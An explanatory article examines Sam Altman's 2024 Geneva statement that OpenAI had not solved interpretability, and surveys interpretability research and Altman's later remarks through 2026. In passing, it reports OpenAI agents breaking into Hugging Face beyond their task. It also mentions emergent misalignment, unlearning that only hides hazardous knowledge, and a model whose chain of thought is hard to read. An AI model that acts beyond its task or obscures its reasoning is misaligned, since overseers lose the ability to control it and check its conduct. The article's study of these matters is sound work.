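# Sam Altman's 2024 statement that OpenAI had not solved interpretability

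## What Altman said in Geneva

On 30 May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in an interview at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." Interpretability is research that tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, holds the summit. Altman appeared by video link, and Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, questioned him from the stage.

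### Why a model's builders do not automatically understand it

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. The model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple units arranged in layers. These units are called neurons, after the brain cells they loosely resemble. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts out a single number, called its activation. The network takes in the user's text as numbers and produces a score for every possible next word.

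A model's weights start out random, and no engineer picks their final values. A training program feeds the network enormous amounts of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After enough repetitions, the network predicts well. The engineers wrote the training program and can print out any weight or activation, but they can't tell from the printout which combinations lead the model to refuse one request and answer another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said of these models in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "you're sort of growing it."

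Older AI programs were easier to understand. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, was also full of numbers, but its engineers could have said what each one meant because they had put it there for a reason. The comparison comes from If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page accompanying a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They are arguing for that view, but few researchers would dispute this comparison.

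The same page has a good example of interpretability working. In 2024 people noticed that language models tended to call 9.11 a bigger number than 9.9. Researchers at the Transluce laboratory had already recorded which passages of text made each neuron in a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, most active, and had trained a second model to summarise those passages in English. They asked the small model which number was bigger and looked up the summaries for the neurons most active around the word "bigger". Some concerned the September 11 attacks, dates in general, and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer.

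Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration. He also pointed out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program, and that knowing roughly what a neuron relates to is far from knowing everything it does. Behavioural testing, which judges a model by what it does in tests and in use, would easily have caught the wrong answer but would not have revealed the Bible verses.

### The exchange

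The fullest English text of the interview is Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), a transcript produced by software from the recording. Digital Watch does not guarantee its accuracy, and the transcript spells ChatGPT as "ChatGBT". There are still decent grounds for trusting it, because it matches almost word for word the quotations on other subjects in Keaten and Chan's Associated Press report, *OpenAI's Altman sidesteps questions about governance, Johansson at UN AI summit*, which SecurityWeek ran in full. A Chinese version by 腾讯科技 (Tencent Tech, 2024), *奥特曼谈AI的机遇与人类自我反思,顺便夸了中国*, also has the same questions and answers on interpretability in the same order. It is a loose translation, so it supports the sense of what Altman said but not his exact words. The authority for those is the video, which AI for Good put on YouTube on 6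 June 2024.

Interpretability came up after questions about languages, the next model and training data. Thompson recalled an interview from the year before, in which Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, had asked Altman what could change in AI to make him much less worried about it. By Thompson's account, Altman had answered that it would help to understand what was going on inside, even in a single neuron. Thompson used chemistry as an example. People want a model that can teach the subject but can't teach anyone to make a chemical weapon, and Altman had wished for that control "in the guts" of the model. A filter that blocks dangerous questions doesn't remove what the model has learned about weapons. Thompson asked Altman whether this was the right way to think about it and whether OpenAI had solved the problem.

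Altman said that safety would require a whole "package", and that interpretability seemed like a useful part of it. He then said that OpenAI had not solved interpretability, the statement that made the headlines. He added that several lines of work excited him, but none had come close to the point where "everybody can go home". He thought that the more people could understand about what happens in these models, the better, and that such understanding could help companies "make and verify safety claims".

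In that last phrase, Altman describes a fairly specific use for interpretability. Suppose a company claims that its model will not help anyone build a weapon. Tests can show that the model refused every time someone asked, but examining its internals might show why it refused and whether that reason would still apply to a question nobody had thought to try. Altman was saying that OpenAI could not yet fully do this.

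If OpenAI did not understand what was happening, Thompson asked, "isn't that an argument to not keep releasing new, more powerful models?"

Altman never answered yes or no. He replied that nobody understands what happens in Thompson's brain neuron by neuron, but people know Thompson can follow rules and can ask him to explain why he thinks something. He said there were other ways to understand a system, and that the behaviour of these ones was "extremely well characterized". He added that he and many others in the field were surprised by how quickly developers had arrived at systems that were "generally considered safe and robust".

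Altman was in effect answering no, on the grounds that knowing how the models behave is enough to go on releasing them. He also made the question somewhat easier for himself. Thompson had mentioned single neurons when summarising the Collison interview, but his follow-up asked only about understanding "what's happening", which requires far less than a full account of every neuron. Altman had already used the brain comparison at Davos that January, when he said that he could not look into another person's brain but could ask for their reasoning and judge whether it sounded sensible (World Economic Forum, 2024).

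Thompson asked what the biggest advance in interpretability had been. Altman named "a great release recently from Anthropic", a competitor, and mentioned no work by OpenAI. Anthropic had released a version of its model Claude in which researchers had strengthened the internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, so the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers.

### What had happened at OpenAI that month

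The question about releases was relevant because, two days before the interview, OpenAI (2024) had announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". OpenAI also set up a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and report to the full board. Bret Taylor chaired the committee, and Altman was one of the four directors on it, so Altman would help write the safety advice for a company he ran.

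OpenAI had also just lost the two leaders of its long-term safety research. On 14 May Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, announced that he was leaving, and Jan Leike resigned immediately afterwards. Fortune (2024) reported that the run of departures had raised the question of whether the company's safety team was being "hollowed out". The two men had jointly led the Superalignment team, which studied how to develop better-than-human AI safely, and OpenAI disbanded it. Three days after Sutskever's announcement, Leike publicly explained his resignation. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, quoted his charge that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." According to Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024), several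 employees had also complained that the company was not giving long-term safety work the resources it had promised.

Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, said on 28 May that he was joining Anthropic, as Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024) reported. OpenAI announced its committee the same day. Two days later in Geneva, Altman praised Anthropic's research.

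Thompson got to the departures within minutes, but first he asked Altman about a proposal from Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry. Harris had said on the same stage that morning that a company should spend a million dollars on safety for every million it spends on making its models more powerful. Altman said he did not know what that meant. He argued that much of the work on GPT-4, OpenAI's main model at the time, had made it both more useful and safer, much as an aircraft designer works on a single machine that has to fly and not crash. Thompson replied that everyone in the room was on Altman's aeroplane and that two of the people most associated with safety had left, so Altman should convince the audience that the wing would not fall off.

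Altman answered by pointing to OpenAI's actions and the models it had released. He said that in the days of GPT-3, an earlier model, people had doubted that anyone could make such systems safe, and that a few years later OpenAI had a product in use at its present standard. He mentioned alignment research, monitoring, and the company's recent work against influence operations. He also thought it would help to move the Superalignment staff closer to the teams doing other research. He had made the same argument about releases, that the record of the products already in use is evidence that the next ones will be handled responsibly. That record is real evidence about existing models, but Thompson had been asking about more powerful ones.

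Thompson was in a slightly awkward position because *The Atlantic* had signed a content and product deal with OpenAI the day before. The Associated Press mentioned the deal when it reported that he hadn't followed up on Altman's answer about the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had complained that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers. Thompson did follow up twice on interpretability.

### How the press reported it

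Keaten and Chan's report covers the governance of OpenAI, the Johansson dispute and the criticism from Helen Toner, a former board member. It does not mention interpretability, and neither does the software-generated summary at the top of Digital Watch's transcript page.

The Observer, an online news outlet, picked out the line. The following week, the Philippine site Inquirer.net retold the story in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works* (2024), and Futurism did so in *Sam Altman Admits That OpenAI Doesn't Actually Understand How Its AI Works* (2024). Both credited the Observer.

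The Inquirer article kept the remark itself, Thompson's question about releases, the brain comparison, and the idea of a package of safety measures. It left out Collison, and with him Thompson's reason for raising the subject, as well as Altman's answer about Anthropic. It also changed the order. In the transcript, Altman talks about the package before anyone has mentioned releases, and his reply on releases opens with the brain and ends with "safe and robust". In the article, he "meandered" until he reached "safe and robust", the brain came next, and the package appeared near the end, where it reads like an afterthought. A reader would think that Altman had floundered and then reached for reassurance.

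Thompson asked Altman whether OpenAI had solved interpretability, and Altman gave a coherent answer of about a hundred words that included a direct "not". Futurism wrote that he was "stumped" when asked how his company's models really function, but Thompson never asked him that. Altman's later reply about releases comes closest to fitting the word because it wandered, but it rested on a comparison he had been using since at least January, so "evasive" would be a fairer criticism. Futurism also cited Anthropic's research as an example of what other companies were doing to open the "black box", a system whose workings nobody can see. Altman himself had brought up that research in Geneva.

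Both headlines use the verb "admits". The word is fair in one sense, because Altman was conceding something inconvenient in front of a room full of government officials. His company had just begun training a stronger model, and he said in reply to a direct question that OpenAI lacked something he had reportedly said would make him worry less. But the word is misleading if it suggests that he revealed a secret. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said the same year that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work", and hardly anyone in the field thought otherwise.

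Some people outside the field had claimed that interpretability was solved, which is one reason Altman's concession was worth reporting. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who leads work on mechanistic interpretability (the search for the specific internal parts and steps behind a behaviour) at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, eventually acknowledged that it was untrue.

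The rest of the headline is harder to defend than the verb. "Doesn't understand how its AI works" covers everything from the training method to the finished product's behaviour, and Altman had claimed to know the behaviour very well. A year later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quoted the Geneva line again and explained it more accurately, saying that Altman and others mean they cannot interpret the "why", the reasons a model does what it does.

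## What OpenAI's research could and could not explain

When Altman told Collison in 2023 that it would help to understand even a single neuron, some OpenAI researchers were trying to explain about 300,000 of them. People had always interpreted neurons by hand, which is unworkable for a large network. Nick Cammarata's initial idea was to have one language model write the explanations for another. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published on 9 May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the neurons in GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019.

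### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

The researchers applied the same three steps to every neuron. GPT-4 first read passages marked with the neuron's activation at each token (a word or part of one) and wrote a short explanation of what seemed to activate the neuron. GPT-4 then used that explanation to predict, without seeing the real activations, how active the neuron would be at each token of a passage. Finally, a program scored the explanation by comparing the predictions with the real activations.

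In an invented example, a neuron's actual activations on the four words "visit Toronto or Montreal" are 0, 8, 1 and 9. GPT-4 has explained the neuron as "Canadian cities" and uses that explanation to predict 0, 7, 0 and 10. The score depends on the correlation between the two lists, which is 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step and about 0 when they are unrelated. The calculation starts with each number's difference from the average of its own list. Multiplying these differences in pairs and adding the products gives 69.5. Squaring the differences and adding them up for each list gives 65 and 76.75. Dividing 69.5 by the square root of 65 × 76.75 gives a correlation of about 0.98. If GPT-4 had explained the neuron as "words early in a sentence" and predicted 9, 8, 0 and 1, the correlation would have been about -0.12, even though the prediction for Toronto is exactly right.

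GPT-4 wrote explanations for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 of them, about a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the neurons GPT-4 explained well were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. The method worked less well on larger models, which was a problem because OpenAI's models were getting larger.

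An explanation could also score well despite being too broad, because the scoring penalized this only slightly. One neuron became active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score.

Even a correct explanation would have left out most of what Thompson was asking about. The explanations described when a neuron was active, but not what made it active or what the rest of the network did with the result. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that responds to full stops, which might be preparing the network to start the next word with a capital letter or might be counting sentences. Because the explanations described only a correlation, even high-scoring ones could fail badly on text unlike the passages GPT-4 had been given, which is where a safety team would most want them to hold. OpenAI wrote that it had "a long way to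 go" before such techniques could reveal behaviours like dishonesty.

### From neurons to features

Many researchers suspected that individual neurons were the wrong unit to study. One neuron in an early image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it seems to respond to several unrelated things, and no short explanation fits it. The leading theory, superposition, was that a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is represented by a pattern across many neurons, and unrelated concepts share neurons. In a network with only two neurons, for example, "car" might activate the first, "tax" the second and "cat" both. The first neuron's response to both cars and cats is puzzling on its own, but the three patterns across the two neurons are distinct. A pattern that matches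 a recognisable concept is called a feature.

If the theory is right, the task is to recover the features from the jumble of neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a small number of active features drawn from a very large set. In the version that OpenAI used, two equations describe it:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

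Here x is the list of numbers passing through one point in the model at one token. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed adjustment, b_pre, from x and multiplies the result by a table of weights, W_enc, to get a score for each feature. TopK keeps the k largest scores and changes the rest to zero. If k is 2, for example, scores of 6, 0.4, 3 and 1 become 6, 0, 3 and 0. A second table, W_dec, holds a pattern of activity for each feature. The autoencoder multiplies each remaining feature's pattern by its score and adds the results to produce x̂, its reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both tables and b_pre to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂.

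Researchers do not specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn. It can use only k features at each token, so it performs best when each feature captures something that recurs in the text, which may be something a person would recognise. Researchers then name the features by reading the passages that activate them, much as they had with neurons. Earlier sparse autoencoders had no fixed limit on active features. Their training objective included a penalty for activity, which kept the number of active features down but also shrank all the activations towards zero.

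In May 2024, Anthropic used autoencoders of the earlier kind on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that was active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. To make the version of Claude that Altman praised in Geneva, Anthropic held that feature at an artificially high level, as the podcast Cognitive Revolution explained. This was an advance on the 2023 neuron study because Anthropic turned the feature up and saw the answers change, which showed that the feature affected what the model wrote and did not merely tend to accompany mentions of the bridge. However, it was only one feature among millions, and its subject was not a safety concern.

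### The GPT-4 study

About a week after Geneva, OpenAI published similar work. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) described an autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens of text in passages of 64 tokens. The work came from the interpretability group within the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had just disbanded, and Sutskever and Leike are among the co-authors.

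Much of the paper is about getting autoencoders to work at this size. Without changes to the training, a large autoencoder wastes most of its capacity on features that stop responding to anything. This happened to up to 90% of the features in some of the team's tests. Two changes to the training, an impressive piece of engineering, reduced the figure to 7% in the largest autoencoder.

To test how much of GPT-4 the 16 million features captured, the researchers ran the model with the reconstruction in place of its real activity at the layer they had studied. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Predictions improve slowly as computing power grows, so GPT-4 lost less than 90% of its ability. But the reconstruction was missing roughly what the other 90% of the computing power had added.

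The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a measure common in earlier papers. Wiping out a layer's activity wrecks the model, and the score is the share of that damage that the reconstruction repairs. Because the damage is so severe, even a poor reconstruction scores high. Gao and colleagues put the 98.2% in a footnote and the 10% in the main text, which was the honest choice. The meaning of a claim that researchers have "explained" most of a model depends on which kind of measure they used.

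Two other findings matter for Thompson's question about more powerful models. Larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy, with diminishing returns from adding features. A large share of the feature activity that the researchers sampled, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear concept. The researchers thought better techniques and greater scale might fix that. But the autoencoder covered only one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, and a list of the concepts present at one layer does not explain how the model gets from a question to an answer.

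### What OpenAI explained in 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to study a worrying problem called emergent misalignment. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, could make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared the features active in GPT-4o before and after such training. Several had become more active. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original model give malicious answers, and turning it down made such answers rarer in the badly trained model. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely repaired the badly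 trained model.

This is close to the use for interpretability that Altman had described in Geneva. The researchers found an internal cause of a dangerous behaviour and confirmed it by intervening. The cause also explains the odd fact that training on bad code affected the model's advice about money or marriage. But they already knew that the model was misbehaving and roughly when the misbehaviour had started. It is much harder to find a problem that nobody suspects among millions of features, with no bad behaviour to guide the search.

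Leo Gao and colleagues took a different approach that November in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models in which almost every weight was zero, so that each neuron had few enough connections for a person to follow. One model had learned to close quoted text in the programming language Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the researchers could trace the whole process. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies the opening mark's type to the end. This is mechanistic interpretability in the full sense, because it identifies specific parts and steps that the researchers could test by removing the rest of the network.

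However, such models are small and take a lot of compute to train for what they can do. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay in favour of the approach, concedes that methods like this "cannot themselves scale to frontier models". It argues that a fully understood GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to build a fully understood GPT-2. That may be true, but GPT-2 was already four years old when Bills and colleagues studied it. By the end of 2025, OpenAI could fully explain a trivial skill in a model it had built for the purpose, but could only partly explain an important behaviour in a model that people used.

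Other laboratories were meanwhile adopting less ambitious goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where it could measure practical progress. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but it has made a similar shift over the past year. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model attacked a real computer system.

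The most authoritative outside assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, concludes that nobody can yet reliably explain a model's outputs. The report, which a large international panel of experts published in February 2026, says that tools using interpretability to verify safety could in principle give stronger assurance than other methods, but that they rest on assumptions and are rarely competitive in practice. The panel also thought that monitoring a model's internal activity could be an efficient way to detect deception, but that current methods were not robust or reliable enough.

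### The return to neurons

Cammarata, who had the idea for the 2023 neuron study, has since left OpenAI for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and has challenged the theory behind sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition, and that most neurons are understandable after all. Altman took a particular interest in his work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

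Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, the image model that had supplied the famous examples. He now thinks its neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a News Room America article based on MIT Technology Review's reporting. He also retrained the model with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had made sense, but by his account 99% to 100% of them did in the retrained version. When he trained smaller versions, he found that their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated concepts as superposition would predict.

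To study language models, Cammarata's team examined Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts the two sides separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In the 2023 study, about 1.7% of whole neurons counted as explained by the most generous measure. The 90% and 1.7% figures don't measure quite the same thing, and Cammarata admits that his depends on how many weak activations one counts and what qualifies as a single job. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". He treats that as one job with offshoots, which seems reasonable, but a stricter judge could count two.

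Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch. This was fair criticism of the language-model figures, which came from preliminary audits, but measurements soon followed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in a newer Qwen model while increasing its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also ran a modern version of the 2023 test. AI agents experimented on neurons and described them in English, and another model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's activity can be described as compactly with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. If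 that holds up, researchers may often not need the extra network that a sparse autoencoder adds.

The best answer to OpenAI's old problem with the full-stop neuron comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output as well as at what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of what activated this neuron didn't mention John. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

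None of this amounts to understanding a whole model. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and he thought Cammarata's essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Individual neurons can be readable even if no one understands how they work together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Cammarata, repeated Goodfire's switching-off test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons at each token, but a greater number of them. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The full explanation of any one answer may therefore be getting longer, even if each part is getting easier to read.

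*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, points out that many researchers have assumed this research makes models safer, and that the assumption is "largely untested". Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, with mixed results. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than an ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples. They were more useful for finding behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model.

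One of their experiments is directly relevant to Thompson's example of a model that can teach chemistry but not weapons-making. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. These models do badly when tested on the subject, so they appear safe, but most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge inside the models without removing it.

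## Altman's other statements on understanding models, 2023 to 2026

The interview that Thompson brought up in Geneva took place at the Sohn Investment Conference on 9 May 2023, according to Upcarta's *Sohn 2023* (2023). OpenAI published its neuron study the same day. Altman answered questions about the same subject at Sohn and in Geneva a year later, so comparing his answers helps show whether he had changed his mind.

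### What Altman told Collison

AssemblyAI has a transcript of the conversation, apparently made by software, since it calls Collison "Carlson". Collison asked whether any discovery would meaningfully change Altman's P(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Altman replied that most of the work between then and superintelligence would raise or lower it. Collison asked for something more specific.

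Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Altman thought RLHF was helpful and made models easier to use, but he did not think it was the right long-term solution or that anyone could rely on it. He said the real goal was to find the exact circuit or set of artificial neurons "where something is happening" and adjust it so that the model's performance changes robustly.

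The people who rate answers in RLHF see only the answers. A model that refuses to explain how to make nerve gas gets a good rating whatever went on inside it, and it might not refuse when someone words the request differently. Altman wanted to be able to change the part of the model responsible. He said that if researchers could get mechanistic interpretability to work reliably, "everybody's P doom would go down a lot". He added that there was "a whole bunch of things beyond that".

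Altman said that not enough interpretability work was happening. Collison found this surprising, given how many people said they were worried about AI safety. Altman complained that most of them seemed to spend their days saying so on Twitter, when the field needed more people doing technical work. He said OpenAI was moving more of its technical staff onto the problem. He suggested that the philanthropists listening give grants to individuals and small groups, and he thought a smart physicist could become a productive AI researcher in about six months.

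Thompson's summary in Geneva was fair, but it differed from the original. Altman had predicted that everybody's P(doom) would fall, whereas Thompson presented interpretability as something that would make Altman himself less worried. More importantly, Altman's standard had been to find whatever part of the model causes a behaviour and be able to change it reliably. He had not talked about understanding a single neuron. His standard is demanding, but much less demanding than the neuron-by-neuron account he dismissed in Geneva.

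### What he had said about GPT-4

Altman appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast two months before the Collison interview. Fridman asked whether people at OpenAI had a deepening understanding of what GPT-4 had learned, or whether it was still a "magical mystery". Altman first talked about evals, the tests that measure how good a model is at a set of tasks, and said that the model's usefulness to people was what really mattered. He then said "Certainly not always" about whether OpenAI understood everything about why the model does one thing and not another, though he thought OpenAI was pushing back the "fog of war". The next remark, a doubt that anyone can ever fully understand such a model, is probably Fridman's, but Auphonic's transcript of the episode, *Sam Altman*, has no speaker labels.

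Altman seemed prouder of another kind of understanding, OpenAI's ability to predict how capable a model would be before training it in full. He called this "way more scientific than I ever would have dared to imagine". Such predictions are useful, but they don't explain why a model gives a particular answer.

*The Atlantic* profiled Altman later that year in *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* The writer judged GPT-4's inner workings too complex for anyone to understand with the tools of the time, but did not quote Altman saying so. A much simpler OpenAI model had been easier to interpret. Alec Radford trained it on Amazon reviews in 2017 and found that one of its neurons represented whether a review was positive or negative. Sutskever, rather than Altman, argued for interpretability in the profile. He said that people need to be able to "point to a concept" inside an AI and direct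 it towards some value, but conceded that nobody knew how.

Altman did use the comparison with the brain, but for a different purpose, to answer critics who said that GPT-4 was only making statistical correlations. He said that, if pressed, they would have to admit "that's all their own brain is doing". He also told the writer about a dangerous AI that OpenAI had built and would never release, so he already accepted in 2023 that a company should sometimes withhold a model.

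Altman put the chance of an existential calamity closer to 0.5% than to 50%. This makes the Collison interview easier to reconcile with OpenAI's releases, because someone who thinks the risk is low can believe that interpretability would reduce it a lot and still see no need to wait for it.

### Whether Geneva was a change of mind

Altman publicly discussed the subject again twice in January 2024, first on Bill Gates's podcast, in an episode recorded before OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Gates was surprised that nobody really understood why ChatGPT chooses what to say. Altman said it was a bit like the human brain, where we don't know exactly which neurons do what, according to Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024).

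Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'* has a longer extract. Altman praised "very good work on interpretability" and said that "the little bits we do understand" had helped OpenAI improve its models, but that the models were vast. Gates predicted that people would understand them within five years, and that this would make the models more efficient and accurate. Altman replied, "A hundred percent." He may have been agreeing with the whole prediction or only with the part about the benefits. He added that people often discover something that works with "no idea what's going on", and make it much better once they understand the science. In this extract, he wanted to understand the models in order to improve them, and safety did not come up.

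Later that month, CNN (2024) broadcast an interview in which Fareed Zakaria asked whether people would just have to trust the black box. Altman repeated his Davos comparison with the human brain. He predicted that AI systems would "explain to us in natural language the steps from A to B", and that people could decide whether those were good steps. He thought verifying or understanding a system would mean something a little different from what people expected.

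Altman also argued for releasing models as they were developed, a practice he called "iterative deployment". He said it gave people time to get used to AI and institutions time to regulate it. On this view, releases help make AI safer, and a company that held back its models until it understood them would lose some of what it could learn from their use.

Altman had already said much the same to Fridman 14 months before he spoke in Geneva, and he had told Collison that too little of the work needed to fix the problem was being done.

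Altman arguably held one view throughout. He told Collison that other work would have to follow interpretability, and in Geneva he called it one part of a "package". In the Collison interview, he already wanted an international agency to audit the most powerful systems and make them pass safety tests before release, but he did not propose that companies understand their models first.

But Altman's emphasis did change. In May 2023 he said that the real aim was to understand the models' internals, and that nobody could rely on RLHF. In Geneva he pointed to the models' good behaviour, much of which came from RLHF. According to *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, hundreds of human testers had rated GPT-4's answers to steer it towards safer ones.

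Altman could fairly reply that the questions were different. Collison had asked about catastrophe and got an answer about the long term, while Thompson was asking about the next releases. RLHF might be good enough for those releases and still fail on a superintelligence. But Thompson asked specifically about more powerful models, and at some level of capability the short-term method stops being good enough. Altman did not indicate that level in Geneva.

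The most plausible reading is that Altman's assessment of the science stayed the same while he gave it less weight in judging whether models were safe. OpenAI's treatment of its safety researchers is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In 2023 the company pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to Sutskever's alignment work over four years. It disbanded his team before Altman spoke in Geneva, though it still published the team's study of GPT-4 soon afterwards.

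### From Geneva to GPT-6 Astra

At the TED conference in 2025, the interviewer Chris Anderson showed what an AI had produced when he asked it to imagine Charlie Brown thinking of himself as an AI. Anderson found it rather profound. Altman said there was "really no way to know" whether the model was thinking that or had just seen it many times in training, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI* (2025). "If you can't tell the difference, how much do you care?" he added. The difference probably matters little for a cartoon, but it matters a great deal for a safety claim, because a memorised refusal may not hold up against a new request. Altman's remark was light and shouldn't be given too much weight, but it shows how readily he judged a model by its output.

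Thompson interviewed Altman again at OpenAI's offices for Atlantic Re:think's *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026), released on 29 April 2026. Thompson first asked whether our understanding of AI is keeping pace with its power, much the same question he had raised in Geneva. He then asked whether chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before it answers, is the key to trusting a model. They spent nearly six minutes on chain of thought, longer than on any other topic in the published outline. The outline lists the questions but not Altman's replies.

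Chain of thought, in which a model sets out its steps in ordinary language, is close to what Altman had predicted on CNN. It can also be useful evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Axios reported that investigators had read one agent's reasoning and found that the agent had recognised the attack was outside its task.

OpenAI's next major model may have made this kind of evidence harder to get. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* (2026) quoted a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra uses a new technique which makes some or all of its chain of thought hard for people to read. Since Davos, Altman had been arguing that we could judge an AI by asking for its reasoning, as we do with people. If the report is accurate, the technique weakens that argument, which depends on people being able to read the reasoning.

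Altman's best-known remark about Astra was a post on X on 1 September, two days before the release, in which he wrote that AI was getting extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". TechRadar and Axios both used the line in articles about how little anyone understands the models, but Altman was writing about consequences, which would be hard to foresee even if researchers could explain every neuron. The post is good evidence that he was worried, but it does not update what he said in Geneva about interpretability.

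The following day he told Axios that the models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expected OpenAI to move only as fast as its alignment and safety work allowed from then on. Much as he had in Geneva, he still cited the track record as reassurance, saying that things had "gone better than people thought" and that OpenAI now had better tools.

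OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Altman called it the company's "most aligned model ever" in an interview reported in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. The same day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Both statements can be true, because a more capable model can do more harm when it departs from its developers' intentions, even if it does so less often than any earlier model.

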